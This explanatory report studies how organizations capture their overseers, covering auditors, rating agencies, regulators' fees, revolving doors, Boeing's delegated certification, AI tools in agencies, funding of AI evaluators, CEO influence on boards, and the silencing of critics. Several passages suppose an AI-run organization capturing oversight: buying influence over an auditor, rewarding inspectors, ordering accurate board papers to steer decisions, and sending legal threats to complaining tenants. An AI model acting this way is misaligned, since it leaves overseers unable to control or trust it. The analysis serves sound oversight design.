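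The audit firm Arthur Andersen had revenue of about $9 billion a year. In 2000, its client Enron paid it $52 million, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for other work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the partner who led its audit than to the firm. In February 2001, senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive accounting, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and a month after the meeting Andersen took him off Enron matters.

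Large fees alone are poor evidence that an auditor has given in to a client. Mark DeFond and two colleagues found in 2002 that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Bass's removal is stronger evidence than the $52 million, because it followed a complaint about particular judgements he had made.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and a company that issues bonds pays less interest if its grade is better. American agencies once charged investors for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to measure how charging issuers affected ratings.

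A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. This saved an issuer about $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of around $51 million.

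After issuers began paying S&P, its ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. That makes the payment the most likely cause, although S&P might have been too strict before. Issuers might also have told S&P more once they were paying, and the better information could have mattered most for weak borrowers.

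The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. As evidence, it reports that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order. But raising every grade by one step would leave the order unchanged, so the test can't detect inflation across all ratings.

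Investors can want inflated ratings too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them buy a risky, high-yield bond without setting aside the extra capital.

An agency's owners may also influence its ratings. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more favourable than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider for larger and longer-held investments. An AI-run organization that bought a stake in its auditor's parent company could therefore gain influence without changing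 the audit fee.

### Fees that do not buy a choice of reviewer

Some overseers charge the organizations they oversee but do not let them choose their overseer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority funds itself with fees from the firms it regulates, and a firm that dislikes an inspection cannot hire a different regulator.

A compulsory fee gives an overseer little protection from the payer's influence if the payer can switch to another overseer. Before the 2008 crisis, American lenders could switch federal supervisors by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office depended on fees from the lenders it supervised, and Senate investigators later found that one of them, Washington Mutual, had provided 12 to 15% of its revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office after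 the crisis.

Drug companies that want to sell in the United States cannot switch to another regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged them fees since 1992, and these now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its drug programme. A company owes more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't pick its reviewers. Approving an extra drug does not increase the agency's total income, because a legal formula sets the total for each year and the agency divides it among the payers. The industry has more influence over the terms, because every five years, before Congress renews the fees, it negotiates with the FDA over how quickly reviewers should decide.

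The fees paid for more reviewers, and decisions came sooner. It is less clear whether the decisions themselves changed. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had not risen significantly. In 2008, Tomas Philipson, Berndt and two colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Withdrawals are so rare, however, that a comparison of withdrawal rates could easily miss a moderate increase in risk.

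Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some figures but kept their main conclusion. If they are right, the harm came from rushed reviews, and reviewers need not have favoured the companies that paid them. The companies had influenced the deadlines, which can affect a decision even when the payer has no say in the decision itself.

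### Jobs after government

An overseer's staff also think about their next job. One account of the revolving door is that officials go easy on organizations that may hire them. The rival account is that they work harder, because a tough record shows the skill that employers want. Officials would move into industry under either account, so counting the moves cannot show which is right.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), the accounting researchers Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tested both accounts on SEC lawyers. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading financial statements between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether the case named the chief executive, and whether criminal proceedings followed.

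Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher than those who did not, which supports the view that they were showing their skill. The researchers also found some signs of leniency in narrower groups, such as lawyers based in Washington. The study includes only cases the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who pleased a future employer by letting an investigation lapse.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the American patent office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might plausibly have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. This suggests that the first result isn't explained only by examiners preferring to work for firms that write good applications. The extra patents were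 worse, judging by how often later patents cited them.

The difference may come from what a future employer can see. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who has won hard cases in public, since her reputation will attract clients. A firm that files patents sees whether an examiner granted its application, and may conclude from a refusal only that she is difficult. Credit rating analysts resemble the patent examiners. Jess Cornaggia and two colleagues found in 2016 that analysts who moved to a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they left, but not their other ratings.

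Neither study of officials set out to test this explanation, and each covers a single occupation in one country. If it is right, leniency is more likely where decisions are routine and almost no one but the applicant is watching, as with permits and fire inspections. An AI-run organization may have few permanent posts to offer, but its agents could still give a retiring fire inspector a well-paid consulting contract.

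### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A company can also supply the people who check it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose the delegates, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 employees worked in this system, and the FAA office that supervised them had a staff of about 45.

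The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. False readings from a single sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA kept most of the certification plans at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2020, a U.S. House committee reported that some delegates knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. A year later, a delegate agreed to a Boeing plan to avoid describing MCAS as a new function, because that description might have meant more certification work and pilot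 training. When Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Keeping the work inside the FAA might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and the pilots could have deceived a larger FAA team too. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended delegation in January 2020, and American airlines had gone almost a decade under that system with hardly any passenger deaths. But the delegates, who were in the best position to correct a false account, depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

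### AI tools inside regulators

Regulators have begun to use AI supplied by companies that sometimes need their approval. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce the text. At a demonstration, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. When he tried it on a topic from the audience, it produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the actual legal text. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

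Google's parent company, Alphabet, also controls Waymo, whose driverless taxis must meet the department's safety rules, and Wing, whose delivery drones need FAA approval. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Gemini's drafts have favoured either company. But a slanted draft would be hard to detect, because people checking a document for mistakes tend to look at what it contains rather than what it leaves out. They could confirm that every sentence in a rule on driverless cars was correct and not notice that it lacked a duty to report near misses.

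An experienced lawyer might notice the gap, but ProPublica reported that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a wider concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who cannot explain why a draft omits something will also have trouble showing that the supplier had no part in the omission.

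The FDA has gone further and made AI part of its daily work. In June 2025 it introduced an assistant called Elsa for employees ranging from scientific reviewers to investigators. Elsa ran on Anthropic's model Claude until February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The FDA then turned to Gemini, which is made by Google, a company that needs FDA clearance for some health features on its watches.

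Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, argued that the FDA could not simply replace Claude with Gemini. The consulting firm Deloitte had built Elsa to find passages in agency documents and give them to the model, and had tuned this process to Claude. The FDA would have to rebuild and retest it. If staff had reviewed a drug application partly with each model, inconsistent analyses in its file might also help someone challenge the decision in court. Chew and Yang advise companies on such risks. They wrote within two weeks of the order, so they were predicting problems more than reporting them.

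Elsa has since become harder to remove. FDA officials quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells said reviewers used to bring data to an AI tool, but now "Elsa sits on top of our data". The firm compares Elsa to infrastructure that could change which information reviewers see.

The order against Claude, a case of a customer putting pressure on its supplier, shows that a government can drop a supplier quickly if it accepts the disruption. But an agency with pending cases may be reluctant to penalize a company whose model its reviewers use every day if doing so means months of disruption. Low prices could add to the problem. Chew and Yang cite OpenAI's offer of a business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 for a year. By the end of that year, many employees might find it hard to work without it.

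Announcements can exaggerate how far this has gone. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) examined a list of 82 AI uses at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including planned and abandoned ones. Many current uses were routine, such as scheduling meetings and comparing documents, and the agency classed only one deployed use as high-impact. The EPA was also considering AI to screen scientific studies for quality and to summarize studies submitted with pesticide applications, where a biased tool could do much more harm than in scheduling.

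### Who pays for tests of AI models

Human-run AI companies also depend on outsiders to test their models, and several pay for this work or supply the models and computing it needs.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI created to measure models' abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced a new model, o3, the following month.

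Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was funding the work. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that drew attention to this, reports that they had to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid sending problems by email, while most apparently believed that only Epoch would have the answers. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more and began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

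OpenAI denied using the problems to develop its models. It had announced that o3 scored about 25%, but Epoch measured about 10% when it tested the public version in April 2025. Epoch suggested several innocent reasons for the gap, including a different set of problems and more computing time in OpenAI's own test, so the gap does not show that OpenAI misused its access. But when a company owns a test and holds most of the answers, outsiders have trouble ruling out misuse, even if the company has behaved well.

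Hiding a test's answers may not make its scores a good guide to a model's usefulness. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete for customers and can invest in raising their test scores. Keeping tests private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers present this as a source of hypotheses because the result depends on their assumptions about companies and customers.

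Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment. Apollo Research generally charges companies the market rate for testing their models. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out both payment that depends on the result and other grants from companies Apollo tests. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's models. These rules prevent a company from paying more for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next time.

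METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, relies on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and describes the amount as significant. Refusing the companies' money makes it harder for METR to hire, since its founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that it has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses.

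An evaluator who takes no payment from a developer still needs access to its models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. She can miss rare failures, and a developer who knows her questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, she can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. She may also need records of how the company developed and tested it.

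The company therefore has something to withhold even from an evaluator it does not pay. METR has still criticized Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that AI would automate its own research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the size and wording of a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its model.

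But the review also shows how much an evaluator relies on the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report drew heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A critical review is good evidence that an evaluator was willing to disagree with the company that gave it access, but it is weaker evidence about reviews that companies never requested or evaluators they did not invite back.

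## How do executives shape the boards that supervise them?

Company directors, like the evaluators of AI models, rely on the people they check for much of what they know. Shareholders elect directors because most shareholders take no part in running the company. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, lets a board manage the company itself or direct the people who do. Most boards hire a chief executive, advise her, set her pay and replace her if she does badly. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care.

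A chief executive can influence the board by helping to decide who joins it, which questions reach it, and what directors know when they vote. This is ordinary work, because somebody has to suggest candidates, draft the agenda and write the briefing papers, and part-time directors rarely have time to do it themselves.

### Why success brings a friendlier board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously chosen boards of directors and their monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can supervise a chief executive who helped choose it. In their model, she and the existing directors bargain, openly or tacitly, over who fills each vacancy. Her bargaining power depends on how much better she seems than her possible replacements, which the directors reassess as results come in. Some directors dislike monitoring more than others, so a chief executive in a strong position can get directors appointed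 who are less willing to monitor her.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why directors might agree to this. Suppose a good chief executive is worth 140 to the shareholders, a poor one 60, and a replacement 100 on average. If the directors think their chief executive is equally likely to be good or poor, she is worth 100 on average, the same as a replacement, so she has nothing to bargain with. A thorough review would reveal which kind she is. The directors could then keep a good chief executive at 140 or replace a poor one at 100, for an average of 120, so the review is worth 20.

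After several good years, the directors put the chance that the chief executive is good at 90%. She is now worth 132 on average, so losing her would cost 32. The review is worth only 4, since it would probably confirm what they already believe. If she threatens to leave unless the next director is someone who will oppose such reviews, directors who cared only about the shareholders would accept, because they would be giving up 4 to avoid losing 32.

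A board can therefore become less independent without any drift. The danger is that directors check least when they are most confident, and their confidence may rest on results the chief executive reported herself.

*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) reviewed the evidence and found that boards seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. The make-up of a board was related to decisions such as replacing the chief executive and setting her pay, but not to the company's performance. This could mean that many boards had struck sensible bargains, or that the usual label "independent" is a poor guide to who supervises well.

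### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied American companies in the mid-1990s. Companies where the chief executive sat on the committee that nominated directors, or where no such committee existed, appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as a lawyer whose firm works for the company. When these companies appointed an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at other companies, so investors apparently expected less from the appointee. Their independent appointees were also more likely to sit on many other boards, which probably left them less time for the new one.

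The companies had chosen these arrangements themselves, which weakens the comparison. But the share price result suggests that a formally independent director can still be a weaker supervisor.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They calculated the share of such directors at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors counted as independent, but 47% were co-opted. About half of the independent directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

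Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do worse than the market. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when the share of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive, was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average. Boards with more co-opted directors also paid the chief executive more, without tying pay more closely to performance, and their companies invested more in tangible assets such as buildings and equipment. The total share of independent directors explained little of this. Co-opted directors who were independent seemed to supervise no better than other co-opted directors.

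These results account for lasting differences between companies. Coles and colleagues also used a change in stock exchange rules after 2002 that forced some companies to add independent directors. The change was meant to strengthen boards, but it also raised co-option because the new directors joined while the chief executive was already in office. The results using this change were broadly similar.

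The weaker link between returns and dismissal could still have an innocent explanation. Directors who have watched a chief executive succeed for ten years learn little from one bad year, and those ten years also give her time to fill the board with people she chose. The researchers adjusted for her length of service, but that removes only part of this problem.

The measure of dismissal is also rough, because it counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60. Such departures were more common when co-option was high and the shares had performed in line with the market. Part of the reason is probably that co-option rises until a chief executive leaves and then falls to almost nothing, so each departure comes near a peak. The study is therefore stronger evidence that co-opted boards are less responsive to poor returns than it is that they dismiss fewer chief executives.

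### Appointed allies and fraud

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely when a chief executive had appointed more of the company's directors and top executives, and that such frauds were less likely to come to light. These appointees seemed to help by delaying detection, making the chief executive less likely to lose her job after a fraud came out, and making the fraud easier to organize.

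A dishonest chief executive might appoint allies because she already plans a fraud. To deal with this, the researchers used events that change her connections by chance, such as the death of a director or executive, which gives her a vacancy to fill. They also used the remoteness of a company's headquarters, which is less convincing because reporters and investigators may pay less attention to a remote company regardless of who sits on its board. As in the studies of lobbying, the researchers could not observe undetected frauds, so they relied on a statistical model to separate the chance of fraud from the chance of detection.

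According to Khanna and colleagues, an independent audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, was the only standard safeguard that helped offset the effect. Ties from earlier jobs, schools and clubs were mostly unrelated to whether a fraud was detected or whether the chief executive kept her job afterward.

Friendship between directors and chief executives may matter more for small favours than for serious ones. A director may find it easy to approve a generous salary for a friend and still refuse to help her hide a fraud. Kim (2009), in *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, linked social ties between directors and chief executives with higher pay. She also found that directors with financial ties to the company did more committee work when the chief executive helped to assign it, and that companies where this happened later performed worse.

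Formal tests of independence mostly cover jobs, contracts and family ties. They can easily miss a friendship, and they do not count gratitude for a prestigious seat. Under Delaware law, nomination by someone with an interest in a deal is not by itself evidence that a director is biased about the deal. If a director of a listed company satisfies the exchange's independence rules, a court must start from a strong presumption that the director is disinterested. This approach is defensible in a lawsuit, where an average across hundreds of companies is weak evidence about one person, but an owner choosing a board can reasonably be more suspicious.

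### How often boards say no

Boards usually meet in private, so most researchers infer what they do from public events such as dismissals. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the full board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, 4,758 pages covering a year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items by hand, recording among other things whether the board had a choice and whether it followed the chief executive.

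| What happened | How often |
|---|---:|
| The board received only one option | 99% of decisions |
| It rejected the chief executive's proposal completely | 0.9% of decisions |
| It rejected the proposal in part | 1.5% of decisions |
| It asked for more information or a later update | 8% of items |
| It took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |

Boards refused only 4.5% of the time on personnel and benefits, and about 1% of the time on business questions. More than half of all items were updates that required no decision. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only once, two meetings later, on the legal papers.

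Government ministers had a say in choosing these directors, and the chief executive could not sit on the board, so co-option is unlikely to explain such near-total agreement. The agreement may have more to do with who writes the proposals. The figures come from a small group of mostly state-owned companies, though Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that interviews with directors of large listed companies give a similar picture.

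Agreement can also be a sign of good supervision. A chief executive who knows that her directors dislike debt will not ask them to approve a large loan. Suppose she has fifty ideas and drops ten because she expects the board to refuse them, and the board rejects one of the other forty. The board's rejection rate would be 2.5%, the same as that of a board that hardly reads its papers and objects to one item in forty.

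The minutes show both executives influencing boards and boards resisting them. Two boards thought the annual budget needed large cuts. One demanded a new budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors then approved it unchanged, which a count of votes would record as agreement.

Boards that rarely voted no could still remove a chief executive. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executives that year or were doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced a departure that might have looked voluntary from outside. One of those chief executives was good at launching projects but bad at daily operations, and he stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they got worse. The directors still concluded that he should go, but only after many months.

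Missing figures are a better warning of trouble than a long run of unanimous votes. Most boards nearly always agree with management, whether or not anything is wrong, but a manager has few good reasons to stop sending a regular report just as the figures in it get worse. Directors can notice that a report is missing only if they remember receiving it before. The Israeli boards asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once in 63% of meetings, so they were not simply passive.

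### Human directors for an AI-run organization

An AI system cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation, because the law requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"). The law also lets a company's charter give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", without specifying "natural". It is therefore less clear whether a charter could give those powers to a second company whose decisions an AI system makes.

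British law is looser: according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, a company needs at least one human director, but other companies can also sit on its board. AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot hold a seat, but a company that follows an AI system's advice apparently could. In 2015 Parliament passed a provision requiring all directors to be human, though the current text of the 2006 Act still contains the older rule.

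One argument for letting companies serve as directors, made by a law professor in a post published by the University of Oxford (2017), is that requiring human directors prevents useful experiments with firms that provide board services. Such a firm might employ enough analysts to check what management tells it, which a part-time director cannot do alone.

A human director satisfies the law even if she approves whatever the agents send her. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on experts chosen with reasonable care. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as an officer, employee, or expert, so a director who relied on its summary might have to argue that the summary was a company record or that a human officer had presented it. She therefore has some reason to want a person to vouch for the summary, though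 that person may not have checked it either.

The companies in these studies had human managers, and their boards met before AI systems could write board papers, so applying the results to an AI-run organization involves some guesswork. The bargaining model still seems useful, even if the AI agents never threaten to leave. In the earlier example, directors think a manager is equally likely to be good or poor. If the manager is instead a set of AI agents, and nobody else understands the accounts, a replacement might be worth only 60. A review would be worth nothing, because the directors would keep the agents even if it showed that they were poor. So as an organization becomes harder to run without its current agents, its board also has less reason to examine them.

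AI agents could skew board nominations towards compliant candidates without planning to. Suppose a seat falls vacant on the board of the residents' association, and the agents draw up a shortlist. If they favour residents who answer messages quickly and rarely dispute a bill, they will recommend people who cause no trouble. Directors may feel little gratitude towards software, but this bias would arise even without it.

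Co-option is also harder to measure in such an organization. It makes more sense to count from the date when the agents first took over the work than from the latest change of model. If the association's supplier replaces the underlying model every few months and each replacement counts as a new manager, no director is co-opted for long. Khanna and colleagues' measure raises a further problem because it includes executives. One AI system may set up all the others, so every "executive" below the board could be its appointee.

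### When every paper is accurate

Suppose the association has $100,000 in reserve and its directors will approve any project worth more than it costs, as long as the money is there. The building could use three projects:

| Project | Cost | Value to residents |
|---|---:|---:|
| New roof | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| Lift repairs | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| New intercom | $30,000 | $35,000 |

In September, the agents put the lift and the intercom on the agenda for decision. The papers give the correct cost and value of each, and the directors approve both. Lower down, the agents list the roof as an update and truthfully report that they had every leak repaired within two days. The quote for a new roof arrives with the October papers, when only $25,000 is left.

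The residents have spent $75,000 on work worth $95,000, a gain of $20,000. If the roof had come first, the directors would have approved it and then the intercom, spending $100,000 on work worth $155,000, a gain of $55,000. The order of the agenda cost the residents $35,000, though the agenda contained no false statements and the directors made a sensible decision in each vote.

The agents may have had a good reason for this order, such as a discount on the lift that expired in September. Or their instructions may reward closing repair tickets, and a leaking roof would generate more of those than a new one. The minutes would look the same either way. The date on the roofer's quote would help distinguish the two explanations, because if the agents received it in August, they had time to show it to the directors with the other two projects.

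Directors could also use their own AI system to search the association's emails for large costs missing from the agenda, though this would not help much if the agents had chosen that system too, or decided which emails it could read. In September, the simplest protection would have been for one director to ask the agents, before the first vote, what other large bills they expected that year.

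## How do organizations under scrutiny silence their critics?

Directors who see only the papers management gives them may first learn about a problem from a newspaper or a former employee. Critics like these cannot order an organization to do anything, but they inform the people who can, so they are part of its oversight. An investor who exposes false accounts helps the owners, and a neighbour who reports a blocked stairwell helps the public.

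### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who first exposed it. The company's own managers or directors revealed 64, and other people exposed the remaining 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
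|---|---:|
| Employees | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% |
| Media | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 3.3% |

Auditors and the SEC together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. The media's share rose to about 24% when frauds with larger fines and settlements counted for more.

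The figure for short sellers is the least certain. They borrow a company's shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The researchers first credited them with 5 cases, then added 17 more because short selling was unusually heavy in the three months before the news broke. Some of those sellers may have been acting on rumours started by others.

More than a third of the employees who spoke up hid their identity. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure, or had their duties changed significantly. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, said his client would never find another job in corporate America.

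Not all of this was retaliation, since one executive on the list received a 27-month prison sentence. But the sample leaves out employees who expected even worse treatment and stayed silent. Auditors had reason to hesitate too. Half of the 16 who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors when other outsiders exposed the fraud.

Employees are the largest group of critics in the table, but an AI-run organization may have hardly any, so it could avoid their criticism without threatening anyone. Scrutiny would then depend more on outside critics, who know less about the organization.

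### How Theranos tried to stop a story

Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. But it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and its own device gave unreliable results.

Tyler Shultz, a young employee, wrote to Holmes that year about problems with quality checks. Her deputy sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. He also warned his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

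In 2015, Shultz and a former colleague, Erika Cheung, talked to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Theranos then invoked the confidentiality agreements it had made its employees sign. Two of its lawyers, waiting at his grandfather's house, handed Shultz a letter accusing him of revealing trade secrets and pressed him to name the reporter's other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Private investigators also followed him. Cheung received a similar letter at a temporary address that almost nobody knew, which convinced her that someone was watching her.

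The company also threatened to sue the newspaper. Its representatives visited doctors in Arizona who had told Carreyrou about suspicious results, and some of the doctors signed statements taking back what they had said. Holmes asked Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the newspaper and had invested $125 million in Theranos, to stop the story. He declined, and the Journal published it in October 2015.

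By then, Cheung had written to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Theranos's pressure worked on some of the doctors but failed against a family with money and a newspaper with its own lawyers. If Shultz's parents had been unable to pay, he might have signed too. If its device worked, Theranos could have answered its critics much better by sending the same patients' blood to its own laboratory and an ordinary one, then publishing both sets of results.

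### Lawsuits that punish by their cost

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, burdens a critic even if the claimant expects to lose. European Law Blog's *Abusing the Courts to Silence the Public* traces the term to the American professors George Pring and Penelope Canan, who coined it in the 1980s.

Suppose a tenant posts photographs of the association's leaking roof, and its agents arrange for a lawyer to sue her for defamation. She is almost certain to win, but her defence will cost $40,000. American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyers, although many states have special rules for lawsuits meant to silence critics, known as SLAPPs. If she can't recover the money, she saves $40,000 by deleting the photographs, even though they are accurate.

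As in the theory of capture by threat, a letter may be enough, and AI agents could send one to every tenant who complains.

The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia faced more than 40 civil and criminal defamation suits when an assassin killed her in 2017. A coalition that campaigns against SLAPPs, abusive lawsuits meant to silence critics, counted 1,303 in Europe between 2010 and 2024. The count depends on the coalition's judgement of which lawsuits are abusive, and it leaves out critics who backed down before anyone sued.

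### Companies that fight short sellers

Some listed companies use similar methods against investors who bet that their shares will fall. *Go Down Fighting* (Lamont, 2012) found that the shares of companies that did this trailed the market by about 2% a month over the following year.

Lamont searched news reports and press releases and found 266 companies that fought short sellers between 1977 and 2002. Most accused short sellers of lying, conspiring or similar misconduct, and some hired private investigators. Companies or their shareholders filed 35 lawsuits against short sellers or other critics. In 66 cases, either the company asked the authorities to investigate short sellers or the press reported an investigation. A complaint to a regulator is easy to make and can turn one of a company's overseers against another. The German payments company Wirecard later used this tactic. Other companies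 urged shareholders to stop lending their shares, which makes short selling harder.

The shares lagged the market by an average of 2.34% a month, which would compound to about a quarter over a year. They did about as badly after angry statements as after legal action, though some companies whose only public response was a statement may have sent legal threats in private.

Lamont argues that these attacks make it harder to bet against a company, so its share price stays too high for longer and falls slowly. But investors can also overprice an honest company by being too hopeful about it. The poor returns are therefore good evidence that the shares were overpriced but only indirect evidence that the companies had lied.

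There is some direct evidence too. The oil company Solv-Ex hired investigators and sued a short seller who had called it a fraud. A court later ruled that Solv-Ex had defrauded investors. In 1989, officials from three companies complained to Congress about short sellers. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of them with fraud, and the SEC found that the third company had made false statements. Lamont says many others in his sample also turned out to be fraudulent, but he does not count them.

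A company's attack on its critics can be evidence of guilt even if many honest companies also attack theirs. Suppose short sellers accuse 100 companies of fraud and 30 are guilty. If half of the guilty companies and a fifth of the honest ones attack their accusers, 15 of the attackers are guilty and 14 are honest. An attack then raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 52%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

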